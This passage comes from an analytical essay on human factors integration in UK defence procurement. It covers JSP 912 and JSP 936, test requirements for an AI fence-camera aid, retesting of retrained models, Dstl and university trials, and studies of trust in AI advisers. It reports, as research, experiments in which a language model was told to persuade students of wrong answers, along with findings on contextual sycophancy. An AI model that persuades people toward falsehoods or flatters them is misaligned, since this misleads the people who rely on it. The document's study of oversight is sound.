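Boardman (2016), in *INCOSE UK HCSE WG update and Human Factors Integration (HFI)*, added that HFI had no strategic owner, that the commands using the equipment had few HFI posts, and that there was no guidance on the HFI process once equipment was in service. He also asked what incentive anyone had to do HFI. These are one small team's judgements, presented on slides without figures, but the team was criticising a process it ran itself.

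### Six stages

The Ministry of Defence's *Human Factors Integration for Defence Systems* (2024), the guidance part of JSP 912, divides human factors integration (HFI) into six stages. Two officials, each called an HFI Focus, share the Ministry's side of the work, one in the front-line command that needs the equipment and the other in the project team that buys it.

| Stage | Main products | Who is responsible |
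|---|---|---|
| 1. User need | First HFI plan; lessons from older equipment; human factors entries in the user requirements; outline of who the users will be | HFI Focus in the front-line command |
| 2. System requirements | Analysis and register of people-related risks; detailed description of the users; requirements for the contract; criteria for judging bids | HFI Focus in the project team |
| 3. Tender assessment | Assessment of each bidder's HFI plan and claims to meet the requirements | HFI Focus in the project team |
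| 4. Detailed design | Supplier's HFI plan; task analyses; interface designs; prototypes | Supplier's HFI manager, overseen by the project team's HFI Focus |
| 5. Test and acceptance | Test specifications and reports; evidence against each requirement | Supplier runs the tests; project team leader answers for acceptance |
| 6. In-service feedback | Lessons from users; updated risk register; assessments of changes | The Ministry's in-service team, with help from the supplier and the command |

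At the start of stage 2, the project team's HFI Focus gathers users, engineers and specialists, usually in a workshop, to identify people-related risks and judge how likely and how serious each one is. The team records these risks in a register and uses it to decide how much HFI work to do. If nobody at the workshop mentions that the camera software will change every three months, the plan will probably not cover it.

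The revised process deals with late user trials by involving users earlier. During detailed design, the supplier should build models or prototypes for representative users to assess, and a joint working group that includes users reviews the results. This gives users a say while the design can still change, but the contractor still has a reason to avoid them.

The process also depends on people with little time for it. The HFI Focus in the front-line command is unlikely to do the job full time and needs only a basic awareness of HFI. The Ministry of Defence says the central policy team does not have the resources to help a project beyond an initial consultation.

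### Requirements that a trial can fail

The HFI team gives "shall not place excessive workload on the user" as an example of an untestable requirement. It does not say how much workload is excessive, who the user is or what the user is doing. A supplier could claim to have met it after a quiet afternoon with an experienced guard, and the Ministry could reject the same system after one bad night. A requirement that names a task, a time limit and conditions tests for a consequence of excessive workload instead, since an overloaded guard will tend to be late. The conditions therefore have to include the busiest night the guard is likely to face.

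Projects cannot copy such requirements directly from Def Stan 00-251. Anthony and Boardman quote one of its generic requirements, that the system "shall accommodate the cognitive capabilities of the specified user population", which is no easier to test than the bad example. The Ministry wrote these requirements to suit any project and accepts that they become specific and measurable only when the HFI Focus adapts them. For each one, the HFI Focus must agree an owner, a minimum and a target level of performance, a priority, and a way for the supplier to demonstrate compliance.

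A first attempt at a requirement for the camera software that labels alarms for the guard might read: "Within thirty seconds of an alarm, the guard shall correctly report whether a person is at the wire, at night, in rain, in the seventh hour of a shift, for at least 95 per cent of alarms." This specifies a task, a time and conditions, but a dangerous system could still pass, because if the software labels 96 per cent of alarms correctly, a guard who repeats the label without looking at the picture will also score 96 per cent.

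A better requirement sets separate minimum scores, such as 95 per cent for alarms the software labels correctly and 80 per cent for alarms it labels wrongly. A guard who repeats every label then scores 100 per cent on the first group and zero on the second, so the system fails the requirement.

The second figure takes a long time to measure. With four wrong labels in every 100 alarms, a trial needs about 1,250 alarms to produce fifty wrong labels, which takes more than a hundred hours at twelve alarms an hour. The test team could insert extra errors to save time, but the software would then seem less reliable than it is, and the guards might check it more carefully than they would at work.

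### Accepting the aid

Suppose the supplier runs the trial with twelve serving guards, who score 97 per cent on the correctly labelled alarms and 83 per cent on the others. The supplier's HFI manager, who planned the test, records the result as evidence of whether the system meets the requirement. The project team's HFI Focus, who has already checked that the test would produce the right evidence, watches the trial and checks that the report describes it fairly. The joint working group decides which risks it can now close, and the project team leader is responsible for accepting the system into service.

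The project gradually freezes the design during this stage. If the supplier wants to retrain the software between the trial and acceptance, the change has to go through formal change control, which includes a log entry and an assessment of unintended consequences that the Ministry of Defence says "must" take place. The supplier would therefore find it hard to introduce a retrained model unnoticed at this point, provided the project treats the model as part of the design.

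The trial also matters more for this camera than it would for one with written rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive half of JSP 936, explains that engineers traditionally trace each requirement for the whole system down to detailed software requirements and the code that implements them. With machine learning, the trace often breaks at the detailed level, making it hard to be sure the software meets the original requirement. The project therefore has to rely on tests of how the camera behaves.

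### The first update

Three months after acceptance, the supplier issues a new release, retrained on winter footage. On the supplier's 1,000 test clips, the new release makes twenty errors, down from forty. But fifteen of those errors are crawling men labelled as plastic, up from five, and recognising crawling men is the job the base most needs the software to do.

JSP 912 covers changes of this kind in stage 6, where its wording is weaker. The project "must" assess changes before acceptance, but "should" assess their effect on users once the equipment is in service. After a significant modification, the project repeats the earlier stages on a suitable scale, and in some cases the whole cycle from requirements to acceptance. This is a strong rule, and a sensible team could use it to repeat only the guard trial.

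However, the guidance does not define "significant". The new release halves the errors and leaves the screen, the guard's duties and the number of guards unchanged, so an in-service team could reasonably regard it as routine maintenance. The Ministry acknowledges that the team may have no HFI specialist, and the team's HFI Focus is likely to have other jobs. JSP 912 now contains some of the in-service guidance that Boardman found missing, but stage 6 has only four of the process's 52 listed activities, compared with 17 for detailed design.

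If nobody assesses the release beforehand, the remaining safeguard is feedback from users, which the Ministry of Defence collects in a defence-wide database of lessons. The Ministry expects entry into service to test a system much more than any acceptance trial, and to expose problems that earlier testing missed. It is likely to expose a confusing menu, which annoys the guard every night. But a guard who sees a blurred shape labelled "plastic" does not know there is anything to report. Most participants in Taylor's experiment on failed co-operation had the same difficulty.

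The project's best chance of catching the change is to write retesting into the contract in stage 2, long before the software exists. Def Stan 00-251 includes process requirements, which govern how the supplier works rather than what it delivers. The project could add one of its own: "Before each release, the supplier shall repeat the guard trial, including wrongly labelled alarms, and report every type of error that has become more frequent." The bid criteria could then credit suppliers that have a credible plan for doing this. JSP 912 also recommends keeping the joint working group going when a capability develops in increments, which would leave a group in place to read the results.

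The main objection is that a full trial every three months could cost more than the update is worth, and a bidder who prices the retesting honestly may lose to one who does not. The base might also buy a commercial product whose design the Ministry has little influence over, and the vendor might issue updates on its own timetable. A smaller trial would cost less, but JSP 912 does not address how to design one that still detects the dangerous errors.

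### What JSP 936 adds

JSP 936 requires any project that develops or acquires military capability containing AI to apply the HFI process in JSP 912. A footnote states that JSP 912, Def Stan 00-251 and their technical guides do not specifically address AI. JSP 912 also says little about automation. It notes that more automation may change the number of staff required, and that even "uninhabited" systems need people to operate and maintain them. It also lists the allocation of function between people and machines as one analysis a project might carry out.

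The Ministry of Defence makes that last analysis compulsory for AI projects, which must examine the division of work in every mode and at every level of autonomy. They must use the analysis to show that people remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, and to understand what those people contribute to safety. For the camera, the project would have to say what the guard should do when he and the software disagree, and Bainbridge would probably also have asked whether he could do it.

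JSP 936 also strengthens the rules on updates by requiring projects to involve users in development and testing, including tests of software updates and retrained systems. The clause makes no exception for small changes, so guards would have to take part in testing the winter release even if nobody considered it significant. A project that cannot comply may adapt the requirement, but it must assess and manage the additional risk.

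The chapter on human-AI teams does not specify how many users should take part, what tasks they should do or what should be measured. A supplier could invite two guards to try the new release for a morning and say that it had involved users, even if the guards never saw a crawling man.

JSP 936 suggests that a project might set its performance targets by showing that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to whatever it supplements or replaces. This is a reasonable way to decide whether an AI system is worth having, but if a project used it to compare two releases, the winter release would pass easily because it makes half as many errors. The separate minimum for wrongly labelled alarms would reveal the problem only if the trial included the new errors in realistic proportions.

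An update can also make earlier training out of date. The Ministry considers it essential that users practise with unusual cases that strain the human-machine team, and with the older methods they would fall back on. This practice is partly meant to help them judge how far to trust the system in different conditions. A guard who had practised only with the first release would now trust the software too much with crawling men.

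Monitoring could detect this without a new trial. JSP 936 lists deciding how to monitor and report performance throughout the system's life as a typical objective of planning, and it describes monitoring a machine-learning system in use as a form of continual validation. This duty is weaker than the one on user testing because typical objectives are not compulsory. Monitoring the camera would also require a reliable record of what was at the fence. If the software labels a man as plastic and the guard agrees, the log will not show the error. The base could send its own staff to crawl along the wire at times known only to the test team, then compare the log with where they had been.

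If monitoring or an incident reveals behaviour outside acceptable limits, the system must come out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. JSP 936 also requires each of the Ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who must ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. When a system moves from development into use, the officer in the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk. This partly provides the owner that Boardman said HFI lacked, although the officer is responsible for AI ethics and assurance in general, not specifically for how well guards and cameras work together.

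### How firm the rules are

JSP 936 often uses the word "must", but its cover note describes the document as in many ways an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were still in development. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. In a later report on responsible AI, the Ministry of Defence calls the directive its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

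Outsiders cannot easily tell how projects are meant to apply it. The second part, which contains the guidance, was not available to the public in July 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a discussion tool created with Dstl. A related Ministry handbook, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, says that business, technical and user groups should be represented so that testing covers operational as well as technical matters. This supports the rule on involving users, but the supplier with two guards available for one morning could still claim to have followed that rule.

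The Ministry of Defence says it will review JSP 912 every two years, which would have meant a review around March 2026. In April 2026, its web page for the document, *Human Factors Integration in defence systems (JSP 912)* (2014), still gave May 2024 as the date of the last update. JSP 936 is due for review by November 2026. Until the Ministry specifies in one of them how much retesting a retrained model needs, each project has to decide for itself and persuade its supplier to agree.

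### A camera that learns in use

These rules are hardest to apply to a camera that uses each dismissed alarm as a correction to adjust itself. The in-service stage of JSP 912 provides for assessing design changes, and change control before acceptance compares a proposed change with a fixed baseline. But this camera changes slightly every night without anyone proposing it, so there is no release to assess and no obvious date for a retest.

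In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence says that planning for a system that will modify itself in use should cover how the project will control the changes and maintain confidence in the system. It also requires projects to provide assurance case by case for each team in which people and AI train together and learn from each other's behaviour. Case-by-case assurance is the right principle, because the camera's behaviour would depend partly on which guards had been dismissing its alarms, but it would be expensive. Two bases that installed identical software in June could have cameras that behave differently by December, and a trial at one would no longer be good evidence about the other.

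## UK trials with AI partners since 2019

JSP 936 requires users to take part in testing military AI but lets each project decide what to measure. Projects might look for examples in trials by Dstl, the Ministry's research laboratory, which has tested AI with military medics, army planners and warship crews. Dstl's public accounts of these trials describe the technology in more detail than the people, and most include no measurements of the people. The most informative figures come from American medics in a related study and from a university experiment with simulated drones.

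### How Dstl organises the research

Dstl lists Human and Social Sciences separately from AI and Data Science among its 22 capabilities. Dstl's *AI and data science* includes human-machine teaming among the skills of its AI staff, and its *Robotics and autonomous systems* includes it among those of its robotics staff. Two human sciences research streams also cover human-AI teaming and decision-making: Humans in Systems, whose name goes back at least a decade, and People Implications of AI.

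Contractors and universities do much of the work. In 2012 the Ministry chose BAE Systems to manage the Defence Human Capability Science and Technology Centre for four years, according to BAE Systems' *Investing in human capability* (2012). The Human and Social Sciences Research Capability succeeded it, with "humans in systems" again one of the research areas and a single lead contractor that would maintain a network of suppliers, according to a Contracts Finder notice (2018). ADS's *BAE Systems awarded Dstl science research contract* reports that BAE Systems won that contract too. It was to last up to seven years, so it may already have ended.

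AI research also has its own programmes and funding. QinetiQ's *Preparing for a future of Human Autonomy* describes HATAS, a programme QinetiQ leads with Dstl through a separate framework, Serapis. The plan is for service personnel and Dstl scientists to develop and assess new concepts together. Dstl and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funding body, jointly fund doctoral training centres and AI hubs at universities, according to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. At a week-long EPSRC workshop, 60 experts from universities, Dstl and other government bodies worked on AI for high-consequence decisions (Defence Online, 2026).

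This spread gives Dstl access to many kinds of expertise. It also means a team buying camera software would have to look in several places to learn how Dstl measures a person and an AI working together.

### The triage trial

In October 2025, Dstl ran a trial with military medics at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. The trial used equipment and methods from In the Moment, a programme of the American research agency DARPA. The programme aims to develop algorithms for battlefield triage that share the decision-making attributes of trusted people (Turek, 2024, *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

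The trial concentrated on triage, or deciding whom to treat first, in cases with no correct answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker before his victim. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers considered how such decisions are influenced by the casualty's moral responsibility for what happened, his likely quality of life, how long he might live, and whether he came from a military background similar to the medic's.

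The researchers first recorded how much these attributes mattered to each participant, using desktop scenarios and then virtual reality. An AI then played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it. The researchers told them only after the exercise that they had been judging an AI.

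Dstl's March 2026 account of the UK trial does not give the number of participants or any results, and the results do not appear to be public elsewhere. Dstl says the findings will inform its two research streams. It describes an AI with priorities set to match or oppose the participant's. It does not say whether the AI was frozen, but mentions no learning from participants during the session.

The researchers profiled the person first and then set up the machine to suit them. The machine did not learn during use, but the design still reversed the 1990 workshop's expectation that the pilot would adapt to the machine.

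### Results from American medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from the American side of the programme in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and give results for up to 64. The attributes differed slightly from the British ones. Both teams assessed moral responsibility and military affiliation, but the American team also assessed how far medics put their own safety first and whether they preferred to search for more casualties or stay with those they had.

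Each participant saw decisions by an AI aligned with their priorities, one with opposing priorities, and a baseline version. Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices were closer to their own. The relationship was statistically reliable but modest, with correlations of 0.22 when the researchers varied one attribute and 0.23 when they varied several. Correlations of that size correspond to about 5 per cent of the variation in trust.

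Alignment had a clearer effect on delegation. Participants who had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. A forced choice tends to produce a sharper result than a rating, because a slight preference is enough to decide it. It also cannot show whether a medic would rather have kept the decision. The British question, whether the participant would delegate to this medic at all, is closer to what a commander needs to know.

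McVay and colleagues also found that the attribute scores predicted what participants did in a freer virtual-reality scenario, including the order in which they treated casualties and their decisions on evacuation. This matters for validity because an AI matched to a medic's test answers would be of little use if the medic acted differently when treating casualties. The researchers' slides do not report the size of these effects.

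### What willingness to delegate shows

A medic may have capacity to spare and know where every casualty is, yet refuse to hand triage over to an AI because it would treat people in an order he finds wrong. Evaluators who measured only his workload and awareness would miss this refusal, but they could discover it before the AI goes into service by asking him what he would delegate.

Riley's model of reliance also covered the decision to hand over to a machine, but it based trust on the machine's expected accuracy. The triage trial had no correct answers, so the researchers tested whether trust depended on shared priorities instead. They also could not repeat Riley's calculation of whether a person and machine perform better together than the person alone. A high rate of delegation is therefore evidence of trust but only weak evidence of trustworthiness, since a medic who favours his own unit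 may prefer an AI with the same bias.

Concealing the AI has a similar drawback. It prevents participants' general opinions of AI from affecting their answers, which is right for testing whether shared priorities matter, but medics in service will know that they are dealing with software. Some who would delegate to a like-minded colleague may refuse to delegate to a like-minded machine, and others may defer to it because it is a machine. Telling the same participants the truth and asking them again would give an estimate of the difference, though their first answers might influence their second.

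The participants also only said whether they would hand over a casualty, without actually doing so, after reviewing the AI's responses with no patient waiting. A medic with thirty casualties might delegate to an AI he distrusts because he has no time to do otherwise. To find out how far workload drives that choice, a trial would need to vary the number of casualties and collect workload ratings alongside the decisions to delegate.

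### Exercise Spring Storm and other field trials

The British Army first used AI in an operational exercise in 2021, according to Tynan (2021). Soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade used it to help plan operations during Exercise Spring Storm in Estonia. Dstl and the Army had developed the software with industry. It processed information about the terrain and surroundings so that planners could compare courses of action faster.

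Dstl says the engine used supervised learning (training on labelled examples) along with other forms of automation. Dstl does not say whether the engine stayed fixed during the field exercise or learned from the soldiers' use of it.

Dstl staff accompanied the brigade to study how soldiers used the engine in practice, including how they came to trust it. No findings from that study appear to have been published. Dstl has claimed publicly that the engine makes planning much quicker, but without giving figures. In IET's *ai engine used by british army during live firing drill*, Major James McEvoy, a user of the engine, called the exercise "a fantastic opportunity" to use new technology while deployed. The public record of QinetiQ's Tornado trial had the same weakness.

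Observing a real headquarters was a sensible way to begin, because planners on exercise are tired, interrupted and answerable to a commander in a way that laboratory volunteers are not. But Dstl would also have needed to know when the engine's advice was poor to learn whether the planners' trust was justified. An umpire could have judged a sample of the engine's recommendations without knowing which ones the planners had accepted. The staff may have done something like this.

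Dstl describes two other trials involving users. In 2021, during a NATO exercise, crews of a Type 45 destroyer and a Type 23 frigate used AI that assessed missile threats and recommended responses. The published account includes no measurements of the crews and no information on whether the software was frozen. In two exercises with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, British and American personnel tested an AI "toolbox" for uncrewed vehicles, partly to check that users understood the AI's limitations. This understanding is better to measure than satisfaction, but Dstl does not report the method, the result, or whether the toolbox learned during the exercises.

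The Intelligent Ship project, which replaced the term "human machine teaming" with "human-autonomy teaming", assessed the usability of a set of software agents at four events, with Dstl's military advisers as operators (Cooke and Tate, *Intelligent Ship Phase 2*, 2023). The team modified the agents between events, so differences in the results could have come from the agents or from the advisers' growing experience.

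### Operators and swarms

A swarm is a group of drones or robots that co-ordinate with one another, so that a person can direct the group without steering each member. Dstl has demonstrated a swarm of more than 20 drones doing different tasks under very few operators. The operators could control the drones on that occasion, but Dstl reports no workload or awareness scores to show how close they were to their limit. Dstl also does not say whether any of the drones' behaviour was learned.

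University researchers have published measurements, but these come from civilian-funded simulations. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (2023) describes a search-and-rescue simulator called HARIS. Researchers can use it to compare a swarm working with untrained users to a fully autonomous swarm, on a score that combines speed and accuracy. A combined score makes teams easy to rank, but it can hide the fact that a team became faster by missing more.

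Researchers at the universities of Southampton and Nottingham also used clips from the simulator to test how changes in swarm size affect operators. Each clip lasted seven seconds and showed drones in four colours flocking across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) compared clips that came after a larger or smaller swarm with clips that came after one of the same size. Sixteen people saw changes of two drones between clips, in swarms of 4 to 20. Another eighteen saw changes of 4 to 16 drones, in swarms of 8 to 24.

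| Change in swarm size | After an increase | After a decrease |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 4 drones | No consistent effect on accuracy; workload the same or lower | No consistent effect on accuracy; workload generally the same or higher |
| 8 or 12 drones | Lower accuracy; little or no effect on workload | Higher accuracy; little or no effect on workload |

Hunt and colleagues interpret the effects of small changes in swarm size as a "workload residue", meaning that people who have just watched a larger swarm still feel some of its burden, while people who start with a smaller one adjust gradually. They suggest that a large change startles the operator and removes both effects.

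A simpler explanation for the small changes is that participants may have repeated their previous ratings out of habit. Someone who has just rated a swarm of 20 drones as 6 may give 18 drones another 6, and someone who rated 16 drones as 5 may stay at 5 when the number rises to 18. The ratings would then lag behind changes in swarm size even if mental effort did not. The steady accuracy fits either explanation. The researchers also report patterns in the averages without significance tests, and each group was small.

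Accuracy fell after a large increase in swarm size, but workload ratings were about the same as for a swarm that had stayed at that size, so an evaluator with only the ratings would have missed the decline.

The experiment did not include a partner trained by machine learning. The drones followed fixed flocking rules, and participants watched recordings and could not give the swarm orders. Hunt and colleagues recruited the participants online. They acknowledge that software could do most such monitoring, leaving operators to assign tasks and deal with new problems. The results concern how people watch a crowd of moving objects rather than how they work with a swarm. The same group has also worked on swarms that adapt to the operator's workload, estimated from blood flow in the brain. This work returns to the approach of the Cognitive Cockpit and faces the same difficulty in establishing what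 a physiological signal means.

### Human control as a set of requirements

Michael Boardman, who criticised the HFI process in 2016 while on the team that ran it, later worked at Dstl on human control of AI. In an earlier paper for NATO, he and a colleague, Butcher, distinguished between wanting such control to meet legal and ethical obligations and wanting it to make the system perform well. They described control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI system and lead to the best possible outcome.

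A NATO team divided control into six dimensions, each a matter of degree. A later NATO group, which included Boardman, turned them into draft requirements. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, presents these requirements as examples for projects to adapt. The work was conceptual, with no participants and no AI under test. The table applies the dimensions to the guard and the fence camera.

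| Dimension | Question for the guard | What the project must define |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can he choose any reasonable response, or only those the software offers? | Sufficient freedom |
| Ability to affect the system | Can he change what it does, or set limits on it beforehand? | Sufficient functionality |
| Time | Can he understand, decide and intervene before it is too late? | Sufficient time |
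| Understanding of the situation | Does he know what is at the wire? | Sufficient accuracy |
| Understanding of the system | Does he know what the software is doing and how good its information is? | Sufficient accuracy |
| Prediction | Does he know what it will do in rain, or with a crawling man? | Sufficient accuracy |

"Sufficient time", like "excessive workload", cannot be tested without a threshold. Boardman and McNeish recognise this and leave the thresholds in square brackets for each project to fill in, probably after trials with users. The dimensions are still useful because they show which thresholds a project needs. A team that measured only workload would have no values for most of the rows.

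Boardman and McNeish note that a person cannot always supervise an AI as it acts, because communications may fail or events may move too fast. People then have to exercise control in advance, for example by agreeing limits, much as the Cognitive Cockpit's pilots agreed contracts before take-off. In the triage trial, choosing an AI that shares one's priorities could be another form of advance control, but only if the medic can predict what it will do with casualties he has not yet seen. Researchers could test this by showing participants a new case and asking them to predict the AI's choice before revealing it.

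Boardman and McNeish say that feedback from users must continue throughout a system's life, particularly after engineers retrain a model. They leave open how to reassess human control quickly during an operation when the AI, the surroundings or the chain of command has changed. Their paper is an overview of research sponsored by the Ministry and does not represent Ministry policy. According to GovConExec, NATO released a report on meaningful human control in January 2026, written by a task group of its Human Factors and Medicine Panel. Boardman took part in a group whose final report was still in draft in 2024, and this may be that report.

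## What the older measures detect and miss in a learned partner

Boardman and McNeish want users to keep giving feedback after engineers retrain a model. But retraining can make a team perform worse without giving its user anything to report, as an invented case shows.

An operator at the air base sorts 100 fence-camera images, 50 from the day and 50 from the night, by whether they show a person. The camera software acts as an aid by labelling each image, and it is right on all 50 day images and 40 of the night images. The operator has learned this, so he accepts the day labels and judges the night images unaided, getting 45 right. Together they get 95 right, compared with 90 for the aid alone.

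The supplier then retrains the aid on night footage. The new version is right on all 50 night images but only 42 of the day images. Nobody tells the operator, who carries on as before.

| | Day images right | Night images right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old aid alone | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Operator with old aid | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| New aid alone | 42 | 50 | 92 |
| Operator with new aid, same habits | 42 | 45 | 87 |

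The aid now gets two more images right, but the team gets eight fewer right and does worse than the aid would alone. The whole loss comes from the operator's habits, which suited the old version. If he accepted the new version's night labels and judged the day images himself, and was as accurate by day as by night, the team would score 95 again.

His workload ratings could easily stay the same. He still accepts 50 labels and studies 50 images, and the eight new errors add no work because he does not notice them. He would report the same success as before on the NASA index's Performance scale. His SART score could also stay the same, since the scene is no more complex, he is concentrating just as hard, and the labels seem as informative as before.

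A rise in workload might even be a good sign. If the operator spotted a wrong day label and began to judge all 100 images himself, at 90 per cent accuracy, the team's accuracy would recover to 90 per cent, but he would have twice as many images to study. A trials team that preferred the lower workload score would therefore favour an operator who had missed the error.

SAGAT could detect the change because its questions have known answers. If an experimenter asked whether each of the 50 day images showed a person, the operator would now be wrong about eight of them. But a test with ten of these questions would miss all eight errors about one time in seven.

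### The same partner in both trials

Trials teams compare scores from two dates to judge the effect of a new display, a training course or a longer shift. With any of the older scales, this comparison works only if the machine was the same on both dates or the team knows how it changed. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review for the Air Force Research Laboratory, finds that most writing on requirements for military systems also assumes algorithms "that perform the same way for every use".

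Operators can make this assumption too. Suppose the operator learned the correct label for every day image and gave all his experience equal weight. After 50 day images with the old version and 50 with the new, he would have seen 92 correct labels out of 100 and would estimate the aid's daytime accuracy at 92 per cent, although it is now 84. If his own accuracy by day is 90 per cent, he would still think it sensible to accept the aid's labels.

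*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested what such an update does to a team. Online workers played a game with an AI called Marvin, which labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned four cents for accepting a correct label and lost sixteen for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the right answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Players could profit only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for example on blue squares.

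Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. The new version made no new kinds of error for one group, but for another it mislabelled objects that the old version had labelled correctly. The second group did worse than players who kept the less accurate old version, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. Their scores later steadied.

The game was artificial, but it gave its players more feedback than the fence would give the operator. The players saw the result of every decision at once, so they had the information they needed to relearn. Without that information, the operator's losses could continue indefinitely.

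Bansal and colleagues also propose a score for how far an update preserves what already worked:

Compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The old aid was right on 90 images, and the new one is right on 82 of those, so compatibility is 0.91. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates to software that predicted reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. Every new version was more accurate than the old one, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. The old versions had learned from 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000. Retraining every three months would usually be a smaller change, so real updates may score higher.

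An update can score high and still harm the team's performance. All eight new errors fall on day images, which the operator does not check. Eight new errors at night would have given the same 0.91 without affecting the team, because he ignores the night labels. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old version was right and that user trusted it. A supplier can calculate the general score from test images alone, but the user-specific score also depends on which labels the operator accepts, which no workload scale measures.

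People may also misjudge an update even when they can compare versions. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people online to correct a simulated agent that moved round a grid, collecting balls and avoiding lava, and analysed results from 280. After each of five rounds of corrections, most participants watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

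Some participants watched both versions on the grid where they had made their corrections. When the update had made the agent worse on average across 18 grids, they chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time. Others watched on a grid where the two versions' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. The first group's errors are understandable, since the new version may have been better on the one grid they saw. The operator could make the same mistake if he saw that the night labels had improved and concluded that the whole release was better.

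Even a single version may behave differently with different people. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items by their survival value, then consulted an AI assistant. Those whose first rankings were more accurate received better advice, though the estimate of this relationship is imprecise (a slope of 0.48, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.13 to 0.83). A trial that used the base's best guards would overstate how well an assistant of this kind would perform with the others.

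### Fixed roles

The DRAWS prediction model, reused NASA weights and EAST's networks all depend on roles staying stable long enough to be described. In the day and night case, the official roles never change, with the aid labelling images and the operator making the decisions. But the operator has changed the allocation of function himself by leaving the day images to the aid. The update disrupts this arrangement, which no design document records.

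Operators' own accounts might not show how they divide the work. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use AI for 33 per cent of tasks, but people given the choice used it for 47 per cent. For easy versions of the tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. The study found no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Adding numbers is very different from guarding a fence, but a guard who says he checks most of the labels may be wrong by as much.

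Roles may also change openly during the work. The National Academies committee points out that people could once learn who did what and rely on it, because responsibilities were fairly static. If tasks pass back and forth between person and AI, keeping track of who has each one becomes part of situation awareness. SAGAT can cover this with an extra question, such as who is checking the north fence at the freeze. SART's ten constructs have no obvious place for it, and an operator who wrongly believed that the aid was covering the fence might still feel fully aware.

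Research on what makes people want to change roles is at an early stage. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) uses a form of chess in which one partner names the piece to move and the other chooses the move. It examines how people's gaze, their emotions and the state of the game relate to their wish to swap roles. Because the study is about preferences, a trials team would still need to know whether the swaps improved play.

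### Noticing a lack of awareness

SART, the NASA Performance scale, trust ratings and the feedback projects collect from users in service all depend on operators being able to tell when something is wrong. Endsley objected in 1989 that people cannot report what they do not know. Recent experiments with language models support her and suggest that a partner can increase people's confidence without improving their knowledge.

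In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students 30 difficult two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded how often it persuaded the student.

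| Model's record in the first four discussions | Won the fifth, when students learned the right answer each time | Won the fifth, when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who learned the right answers became more wary of a bad adviser, though it still persuaded most of them. Those who did not were as easily persuaded by an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right. These results come from two experiments run at different times, with 123 and 128 students. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned the feedback at random and confirmed the pattern, even though the last discussion was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence.

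The students' confidence is most relevant to self-rating measures. In the first experiment, average confidence in the answer to the fifth question rose from 21 to 76 per cent during the discussion, while accuracy went from 51 to 47 per cent. A scale on which people rate their own understanding would probably have recorded a large gain. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) also describes a disconnect between performance and self-assessment among 246 people who used AI on problems from a law-school admission test.

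Self-reports partly distinguished good advisers from bad ones. Without feedback, students rated the always-wrong adviser as mistaken more often than the always-right one, by 4.0 to 3.0 on a seven-point scale, although it persuaded them just as often. But they also gave 4.0 to the adviser that was right half the time, so the ratings did not separate it from the one that was always wrong.

The fence case differs from this experiment in ways that probably help the operator. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard and told the model to be persuasive, whereas the camera software only attaches a label. Experienced guards also know what a person looks like. On their first question, before the model had a track record, students were more often persuaded of true answers than false ones (84 per cent against 57 per cent, over the first two experiments). People with firm views can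 therefore resist some bad advice. This resistance helps only if the operator looks at the day images, which he has stopped doing.

An unchanged rating does not prove that an operator has learned nothing, either. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. After each decision, people learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future, from 0 to 100. The rating stayed the same in 67 per cent of cases. When it changed, the change was nearly as large as a statistical benchmark implied.

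Biswas and colleagues warn that a person may leave a rating unchanged because they have not changed their mind, because they have changed it too little to bother moving the slider, or because they are rounding. If the operator's trust rating for the aid stays at 80 after the update, an evaluator cannot tell why.

### A known right answer

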